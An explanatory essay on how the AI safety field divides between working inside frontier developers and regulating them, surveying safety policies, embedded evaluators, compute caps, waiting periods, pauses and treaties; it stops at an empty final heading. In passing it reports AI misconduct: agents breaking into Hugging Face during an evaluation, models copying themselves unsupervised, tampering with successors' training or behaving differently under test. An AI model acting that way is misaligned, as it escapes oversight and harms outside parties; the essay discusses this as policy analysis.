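# Working inside AI developers or regulating them from outside: how the AI safety field divides

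## The two strategies and how the field came to divide over them

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. Its organisations fear that someone will use an AI model to engineer a pandemic, that one company or government will gain unchecked power through AI, and above all that people will lose control of the models. Developers are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work people do, and then superintelligence, which would outdo people at nearly everything. Nobody has a dependable way to make such a model's goals match what its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. If a superintelligent model had the wrong goals, its makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and the most worried people in the field think that could end in human extinction.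 Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the list of worries has grown since 2023 to include job losses and child safety.

Few companies can train the most capable general models, because doing so takes enormous computing power. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Lawmakers need a more precise test than a list of names. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, suggested that the rules might cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passes a set amount. Regulators could then look at a company's whole conduct, including things that tests of a finished model would miss, such as how it guards secret algorithms and whether it would notice an insider sabotaging its safety systems.

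Some people in the field try to reduce the danger from AI by working within or alongside the companies that develop it. They join safety teams, test models before release or persuade managers to adopt safeguards, and they accept that development continues in the meantime. Others hold the external-regulation position, which is that safety requires binding limits set and enforced by bodies the developers do not control. The strictest limit they propose is a pause, a temporary or conditional halt to training more capable systems.

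People within AI safety who share a fear of losing control of AI disagree over whether to work inside AI companies or regulate them from outside. This disagreement is separate from the one between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned mainly with discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers as treating it as a problem of justice.

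### Where a person works and what limits that person wants

Deciding whether a person should work for a frontier developer does not settle what limits that person wants placed on frontier developers, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

Some employees of AI companies want outside limits. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so even staff who want a slowdown may need a government to impose it on everyone.

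Outsiders do not have to call for a halt to AI development. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, whose staff searched the model for dangerous capabilities. They did the same with Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2, and each time they concluded that the version they tested lacked such capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing*, which recounts these tests, proposes that all frontier developers stop certain research if a future evaluation finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under that scheme, an outside evaluator has no reason to call for a halt until a model fails an evaluation.

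In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research says he spends most of his time on relatively cheap measures that AI companies could adopt. He works outside the companies because he thinks a job inside one carries substantial risks for a person's judgement.

People in the field also disagree about which employer to choose, and this dispute is separate from the one over regulation. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin argues that people worried about AI should not work at Anthropic, though he grants that some staff there do very useful safety research. He writes that dozens of others make Anthropic's models more capable because they believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong about the benefit. Someone could follow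 Samin's advice and still want only light regulation, or campaign for a treaty while working at Anthropic.

The two questions affect each other. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, mentions someone at a top AI company who would have signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence but feared the effect on his career. An OpenAI employee replied that colleagues could sign without professional harm, and that as far as he knew nobody had suffered for signing an earlier petition in support of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier developers. Other commenters pointed out that the employee could not speak for future managers or future employers. Company staff may therefore want stricter limits than they say in public, though it is hard to know how much stricter.

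### How safety research came to live inside the developers

Some of the people who first warned about superintelligence had originally wanted it to arrive quickly. Justen begins the story around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. Its members included Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager who wanted to bring about runaway machine intelligence as fast as possible. By 2001 Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI. In 2010 he introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who within weeks made the first major investment in DeepMind. Yudkowsky never found a design that satisfied him, and he later became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development.

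Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI five years later. According to Justen, they wanted to keep Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship", and OpenAI warned in its founding statement how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it badly. In 2021 seven senior staff left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leaders to take safety seriously enough, and started Anthropic. Both companies thus began partly as safeguards against an earlier developer and added competitors to the race.

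Money and people tied the new companies to the safety field. Much of the field's funding came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official grant area in 2016 and has since directed more than $530 million to it. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic, and the head of its AI governance grants sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

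Safety researchers inside the companies worked on the same models as everyone else. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, bitterly describes the results. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment theorist, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The method made models safer to talk to and far more useful. Amodei pushed for larger language models partly because, he argued, safety research needed a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Another OpenAI team taught a model to browse the web, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. The essay's writer believes ChatGPT inherited much of that team's code.

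The author concludes that people could no longer draw a clear line between making AI safe and making it more capable. This is one participant's account, and parts of it are disputed. Christiano, for example, has argued that human feedback was not very important to ChatGPT's success. The author is a more reliable source on the field's reluctance to criticise the companies. Before ChatGPT, there were only a handful of public discussions of the subject. When Adam Shimi posted one, the author voted strongly against it, apparently fearing that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and is now horrified to have done so.

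The writer Scott Alexander started another of those discussions in 2022. He compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties and moved freely between each other's jobs. Two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest AI developers, yet many in the field believed their best chance was to delay superintelligence. Readers kept asking him why the movement did not oppose the companies the way environmentalists oppose oil firms.

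Alexander mostly defended the arrangement and thought the case for turning on the companies was weak. He argued that a campaign of shame would do most harm to the companies that responded to it, and the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety, or eventually to China. The friendly companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Open hostility might also turn AI researchers in general against the safety field, which hoped to recruit some of them.

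His comparison had OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 and a less careful rival in 2044, dates he said he had made up. He allowed that if slowing the careful companies delayed superintelligence by thirty years instead of four, researchers might make enough progress on alignment to change his conclusion. So even the standard defence of cooperation in 2022 depended on a guess about how far behind the less careful companies were. He was also open to government regulation, including rules that the largest companies would welcome because they shut out smaller competitors.

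OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and the argument moved out of blogs and forums. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of the biggest companies selling AI, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had not signed.

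### What people have called the split

Later in 2023, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a global pause, wrote of an "inside game", working within the system one hopes to change, and an "outside game", putting pressure on it from outside. She had come from animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate welfare reforms with meat producers while others protest or break into farms to film the conditions. Elmore thought AI safety had neglected the outside game because, until ChatGPT, most people would have dismissed the danger as science fiction, so only quiet work had a chance. She thought this reason no longer held.

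Anyone who uses Elmore's terms accepts that the inside and outside games serve the same end, and that companies concede more to polite reformers when impolite ones are pressing them too. Samin would disagree, because he thinks Anthropic's safety-minded staff are helping to cause the problem. Elmore's distinction also differs from the one between companies and regulators. She counted people quietly seeking influence in government among the existing, mostly inside, approaches, so an official drafting a binding law could be playing the inside game. Activists playing the outside game have meanwhile targeted Anthropic, which safety researchers founded. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

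Shlegeris sorts people by the cost of what they ask for. His "radicals" want costly restrictions on AI development, and his examples are PauseAI campaigners and the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. His "moderates" look for cheap safeguards that a company might adopt on a small budget, and try to raise that budget a little. He warned at the outset that the categories were probably misleading. He also admitted that he had mostly equated being a moderate with dealing with company staff, although a moderate could just as well lobby for very mild regulation.

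Yudkowsky objected that "moderate" was a flattering word. He said people in that circle are selected for believing things that sound reasonable, and cited a forecast from Open Philanthropy's side, made before ChatGPT, that put the median date for AGI around 2050. Another commenter answered that moderate beliefs and moderate strategies are different things, and that Shlegeris was defending the strategies. The distinction is useful because a person may think extinction is likely and still work on a cheap safeguard, since it is the only one a company will accept this year.

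Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, sorts people into two camps by their attitude to the race to build superintelligence. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it. He expects these attitudes to shape policy views, with Camp A tending to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B wanting binding standards like those for medicines, which a company must meet before it sells anything. As evidence that the camps are real, he says he invited the head of every US frontier developer to sign the 2025 superintelligence statement and none did.

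The link between racing and voluntary rules has since looked weaker. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Amodei was calling for government regulation and for coordination between frontier developers, and that OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. This does not refute Tegmark, because a chief executive can easily support regulation in public until a particular bill arrives. But stated support for binding rules is no longer enough to place someone in Camp B.

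The OpenAI employee who had reassured his colleagues about signing also fits Tegmark's scheme badly. He wants what he calls thoughtful regulation but opposes a prohibition on superintelligence because he expects it to drive development into secrecy. Another commenter proposed three groups: people who think the race is nearly impossible to stop and so work on building superintelligence safely, people who think it is nearly impossible to build safely during a race and so work on stopping the race, and people unsure enough to support both. One reader dismissed the third group as fake, saying almost nobody with influence behaves that way. Others said they did, and one pointed to Open Philanthropy's grants for both technical research and work towards international agreements.

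A similar quarrel broke out on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone reposted Tegmark's essay and complained that most of effective altruism belonged in Camp A. A reader replied with a poll of 39 forum users, in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of immediate pause, 21% wanted a pause triggered by a particular event or threshold, and only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe US lab. The original poster was not persuaded, because the poll included no large donors and nobody from Open Philanthropy. The poll proves little either way, since its 39 respondents were self-selected. It also measured what members wanted, whereas the complaint was about where the movement's money and influence went.

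Observers use "accommodationist" for people who seek safety by working within or with frontier developers and who accept that development continues. Neither Shlegeris nor Tegmark uses the term. The definition combines a place of work with a policy view, so it fits some company staff well and others hardly at all. For example, an employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" works within a developer but may not accept that development continues.

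Some people object to naming the sides at all. Raemon, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Tegmark's essay appeared, agreed that the disagreement was real but worried that naming two groups would help create them. He thought a title asking which side readers are on invites them to defend an identity instead of examining a belief. Some research supports this worry. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) is about the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, but it draws on a general finding from political science that conflict is more likely to turn destructive once people have sorted their opinions into mutually exclusive groups. Sorting leaves fewer "surprising validators", the paper's term for people whose mixed views make each group intelligible to the other. An Anthropic researcher who supports a ban would be an example.

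Defenders of Tegmark's terms reply that sharing a name was also harmful. For years "AI safety" covered both people trying to prevent superintelligence and people trying to build it, and one commenter welcomed the essay for breaking up that alliance. The objection seems right, but addressing it doesn't require dividing people into camps. A campaigner can press people hard on whether racing is acceptable without assigning them to a group.

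The division into two camps also leaves out some positions. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides, and the replies to Tegmark show similar variety even within AI safety. One commenter complained that the division omitted his own position, which was that the world should try for strong global coordination, researchers should also prepare for a future in which the race continues, and a comparatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. These views are consistent with each other, but together they fit neither Camp A nor Camp B.

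## The positions between, from company safety policies to an international ban

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that developing AI safely depends on safety progress (learning to build more capable models safely), risk evaluation (working out how dangerous the next step would be) and capability restraint (being able to hold back when it is too dangerous). Safety researchers inside a company mostly contribute safety progress, and outside testers contribute risk evaluation. Most other proposals since 2023 are attempts at capability restraint, and they differ greatly in how much a developer would have to give up. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

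### Research and promises inside the companies

Safety research inside a developer constrains the developer least. The researchers look for ways to give models better goals, catch misbehaviour and predict what a model can do. Managers decide which findings to use, and no event or outsider can oblige them to use any. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ such researchers. Shlegeris's moderates do similar work from outside.

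A frontier safety policy is a developer's published plan for what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025. They mostly take an if-then form: if tests show that a model has reached a set level of capability, the company must have matching safeguards before it goes further. Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI promised to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reached its "High" threshold, and to have safeguards even during development for one that reached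 "Critical".

Eight of the twelve developers set conditions under which they would halt development, while Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere did not. Those eight chose their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether their safeguards were good enough. All twelve explained how they would revise their policies, so a company could change a threshold it found inconvenient.

### Testers, embedded evaluators and disclosure laws

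METR and similar groups test models for dangerous capabilities, usually shortly before release. The developer decides whether to invite them and what to do about the results. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that these tests come too late. Company staff often use a model long before the public does, and in that time a model with the wrong goals might set up unsupervised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers everything the model does, which a tester who sees only the finished model cannot check. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

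Apollo cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it has been preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, but the incident does support the argument.

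An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with roughly an employee's access to a developer's models, staff and processes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun this work and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

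*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the current arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor answers to the state and has legal powers, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and cannot stop anything.

OpenAI has gone less far. On 12 September, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a weaker promise, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

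Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Transparency laws add a limited legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. This makes a frontier safety policy enforceable but leaves most of its content to the company, so a developer can comply by setting a lax threshold and keeping to it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is slightly more demanding here because companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

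### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Anthropic's proposals moved well beyond disclosure during 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei asked in June for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic's detailed proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for regular risk reports and independent evaluation on top of the disclosures that California and New York already required. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* lists among the terms that developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

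OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, found that the framework covered preemption, which would stop US states from making their own rules, in far more detail than it covered tests, thresholds and assessors. A law built on that framework could remove state rules before anything effective replaced them. Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

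In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed slowing the advance of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He called this "pacing" and described three steps. First, frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

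Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf did not think the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

The step that relies on agreement between companies has a legal problem because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

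In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from what companies might agree to what Congress should require. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five principles, which amount to the following:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
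2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or its use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators roughly employee-like access.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement.
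5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

He paired these rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China. He also wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his passages on federal law and liability with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

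The power to block a model is hard to place on a spectrum from inside to outside. Amodei runs a frontier developer, opposes a pause and expects development to continue, which makes him an accommodationist by the usual definition. Yet he is asking for binding limits that bodies outside his control would enforce, including on his own unreleased models. Rules that bind everyone might help the leading company stay ahead, but a company seeking only to protect its lead would have little reason to defend stricter state laws and its own liability in court.

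Much would depend on how officials judged an "unacceptable" risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed AI forecasts, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power, despite what he calls "many huge problems", because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

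### Waiting periods and caps on computing power

A ban on "full" recursive self-improvement needs a workable boundary, because developers already use AI models for much of their ordinary engineering. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, so opponents could misrepresent what its supporters wanted. By the end of 2026, the most concrete answers were waiting periods and compute caps.

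Under a waiting period, a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later models until a fixed time has passed. Amodei suggests that the law set a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day period. The AI Futures Project had proposed a longer one in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that, for AI research, developers use only models trained at least nine months earlier. Auditors would check whether what the models were doing counted as AI research.

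Lifland and colleagues see several advantages in the waiting period. The public would probably get a new model before the developer could use it to build the next one, so society would have more time to react. A model with bad goals would have to wait before it could interfere with its successor's design. The rule would also constrain developers most if AI models were greatly speeding up research. Someone who doubts that this will happen would expect to lose little by accepting the rule, since older models would do nearly as well.

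A compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a developer may use to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a developer log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In their illustration, a developer that had been using 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers would cut the first share to about 20% and raise the second to about 51%. They use a 15% cap for their own estimates. The developer would improve its models more slowly but would not necessarily lose revenue, because its chips would still earn money.

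The difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes models more capable, even when it also makes them safer, and admit they have no precise definition. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the longer version of the proposal, also concedes that their basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

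The project's August proposal tried to avoid the problem of definition. Lifland and colleagues suggested that at least 70% of computing power go to serving customers and 25% to safety work whose code and results the developer must publish, with limited exceptions. A developer that slipped capabilities research into the published share would pay for all of that research and give its competitors the benefit. Auditors would need to check only that the company had published the work. But a company might keep its best algorithms out of safety experiments for fear of leaking them, which would make the experiments less useful.

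These limits would apply continuously once a government adopted them. The Institute for Progress, another US think tank, prefers an if-then version. It would first define which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and would encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only after they crossed a threshold. This places fewer demands on developers now, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

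### Compute caps or proof of safety

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about what should set the pace. According to Lifland, Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Westover criticises this general approach in a post on the project's blog, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). In the version he describes, a company must make a convincing argument, called a "safety case", that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has met their objections.

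Westover's main complaint is that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve the models. He expects this to end in a kind of regulatory capture, where dangerous development continues with the auditors' approval.

He also thinks that even perfect judgements about each model would not be enough. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms and build the dangerous model, even if the company never deployed it. A company that plans to stop only when a model looks dangerous may also find that stopping takes longer than expected, even if it sees the danger clearly. Rivals also have more reason to believe a company that slows down now than one that promises to stop later.

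The AI Futures Project had itself made several good arguments for the other side. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that a maximum level of risk, enforced through outside assessments, was their best guess at the ideal system. A constant compute cap adds most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, and they would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and models can help with safety research. A risk limit would also encourage safety measures that a cap would not. If staff catch a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, for example, the company should withdraw that model and fix the problem, but a general slowdown would not make it do so. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer designs even when they cost more to run.

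Their numerical example shows that such a system might permit far more risk than ordinary safety regulation. They imagine assessors who put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed, and who think regulation could reduce it to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, they translate this into a permitted risk of roughly 1% per company per month. If each company ran an independent 1% risk every month for eighteen months, the combined chance of a takeover would be about 42%. US aviation rules, by comparison, limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

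The two articles disagree less than they seem to. The August proposal treated risk limits as the best system if someone could run it competently, and Westover objected in November that nobody can yet. He accepts that risk assessment matters and wants researchers to develop it. For now, he prefers something simpler, such as a six-month waiting period or a severe compute cap.

The dispute is therefore about whether auditors can judge danger soundly before commercial pressure overwhelms them. Compute caps require judgement too, because auditors must decide which work improves capabilities. But misclassifying some computing power is less serious than accepting a bad safety case, which may let a dangerous model through. A cap also applies equally to every company, so officials would find it harder to favour or punish particular developers. These are strong reasons to start with a cap, though it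 could not replace the power to withdraw a particular model that has misbehaved.

### Pauses that begin on a signal

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that a developer whose model fails an evaluation should pause certain kinds of research and notify its competitors, who would pause the same activities. Researchers would then study the dangerous capability, and the developers would resume the paused work only once they had adequate safeguards.

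Alaga and Schuett described four ways to enforce this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire one auditor to test all their models. A government could require the whole procedure by law. The same trigger could therefore be part of a voluntary arrangement or strict regulation. In either case, it would protect people only against capabilities that the tests could detect.

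In a "surgical pause", a term Scott Alexander used in his 2023 summary of the debate about pausing, the company or country that leads in AI stops development for a while and resumes before a rival catches up. Because it can use up its lead only once, the best time to stop is just before AI becomes dangerous, when the available models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for safety research on them to be useful. The leader or its government decides when that time has come.

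Amodei now reasons about timing in much the same way, although he wants a slowdown rather than a stop. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models.

The surgical pause depends on recognising the right moment and acting on it. Lifland and colleagues point out that a government waiting for a particular milestone might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it had already passed a more dangerous one. They want governments to practise milder forms of pacing first.

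### An international slowdown, a halt and a permanent ban

Lifland's two main disagreements with Amodei both concern how far restraint should go. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and says little about international coordination. Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal.

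Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about pausing AI development. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. The project would have American development resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would want development to go as slowly as possible without losing the race, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

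The project's proposed deal is Plan A, which it presented in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without action by the US and Chinese governments. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries continue towards superintelligence slowly and safely. The participants would make all AI research public. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapsed, so that idle chips could not be used in a sudden race.

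MIRI's researchers want to stop the advance of AI rather than slow it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave anything smaller unrestricted. Developers had already passed this ceiling with models such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

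To enforce these limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and would disrupt a project by other means if those failed.

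The draft also bans some AI research. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they make an exception because better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without being monitored. Without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were inspecting home computers. Only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the relevant research, so the coalition would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

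Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades. Conditions for ending it might include a proven record of solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and that a government could abuse its surveillance powers. They also say the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with measures that make each country's activities easier to see, then building up in stages.

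PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt of this kind. It wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control, with an international agency to decide what may go ahead. Because the halt is conditional, PauseAI's aim is close to MIRI's, but it uses different methods, recruiting members of the public to lobby politicians and hold lawful protests.

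Stop AI, a smaller group based in the San Francisco Bay Area, demands that governments ban superintelligence permanently. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in acts of civil disobedience. They argue that nobody could ever prove a superintelligent system would stay safe forever, so no amount of research would justify lifting the ban. Their position rules out the discussion that PauseAI's members can have with safety researchers about what evidence of safety would be sufficient.

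### Why the positions do not form a single line

A proposal can restrict one part of a company's business more than another. Under MIRI's treaty, developers could keep selling their existing models but could not train better ones. Under Amodei's second principle, they could keep training better models, but an official could block the release of one that had cost the company billions.

The proposals also have supporters in more than one camp. The AI Futures Project, which wants a pause, backs Amodei's demands for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The compute cap it proposes would depend on auditors with extensive access to the companies. The table lists the positions roughly from least to most restrictive.

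| Position | Trigger | Enforcer | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research inside a developer | None | Company managers | Company safety teams |
| Frontier safety policy | A model reaches a capability threshold | The developer | Twelve developers in December 2025 |
| Outside testing | A planned release | None; the developer invites testers | METR, Apollo Research |
| Embedded evaluators | None; continuous | The developer, or a regulator if law requires it | Anthropic, METR, Apollo Research; OpenAI in part |
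| Transparency law | A developer passes a set size | State government | California, New York |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | Unacceptable risk to the public | Government agency | Amodei, Lifland |
| Waiting period | A significantly more capable model finishes training | Government agency and auditors | Amodei, Lifland and colleagues |
| Compute cap on AI research | None, or a threshold of automated research | Auditors and government | Larsen and Dean; Institute for Progress for the conditional form |
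| Pacing by proof of safety | Auditors reject the company's safety case | Auditors and government | Amodei, by Lifland's account |
| Coordinated pausing | Any developer's model fails an evaluation | Developers, a shared auditor or government | Alaga and Schuett |
| Surgical pause | Dangerous AI seems close | The leading company or its government | Named by Alexander; Amodei shares the reasoning about timing |
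| Negotiated slowdown (Plan A) | A US–China deal | Both governments, checking each other | AI Futures Project |
| International halt | A treaty; ends when set conditions are met | Coalition led by the US and China | MIRI |
| PauseAI's conditional halt | A treaty; ends with safety and democratic control | International agency | PauseAI |
| Permanent ban | None; never ends | Governments | Stop AI |

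## The arguments for each strategy and the replies

People who want a permanent ban on superintelligence and people who design safeguards at Anthropic mostly fear the same things. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander quotes David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in an online debate and came away thinking that the vast majority of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. Optimists about alignment opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe. If Manheim is right, evidence could also settle much of the disagreement over working inside AI companies.

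### Access to the models

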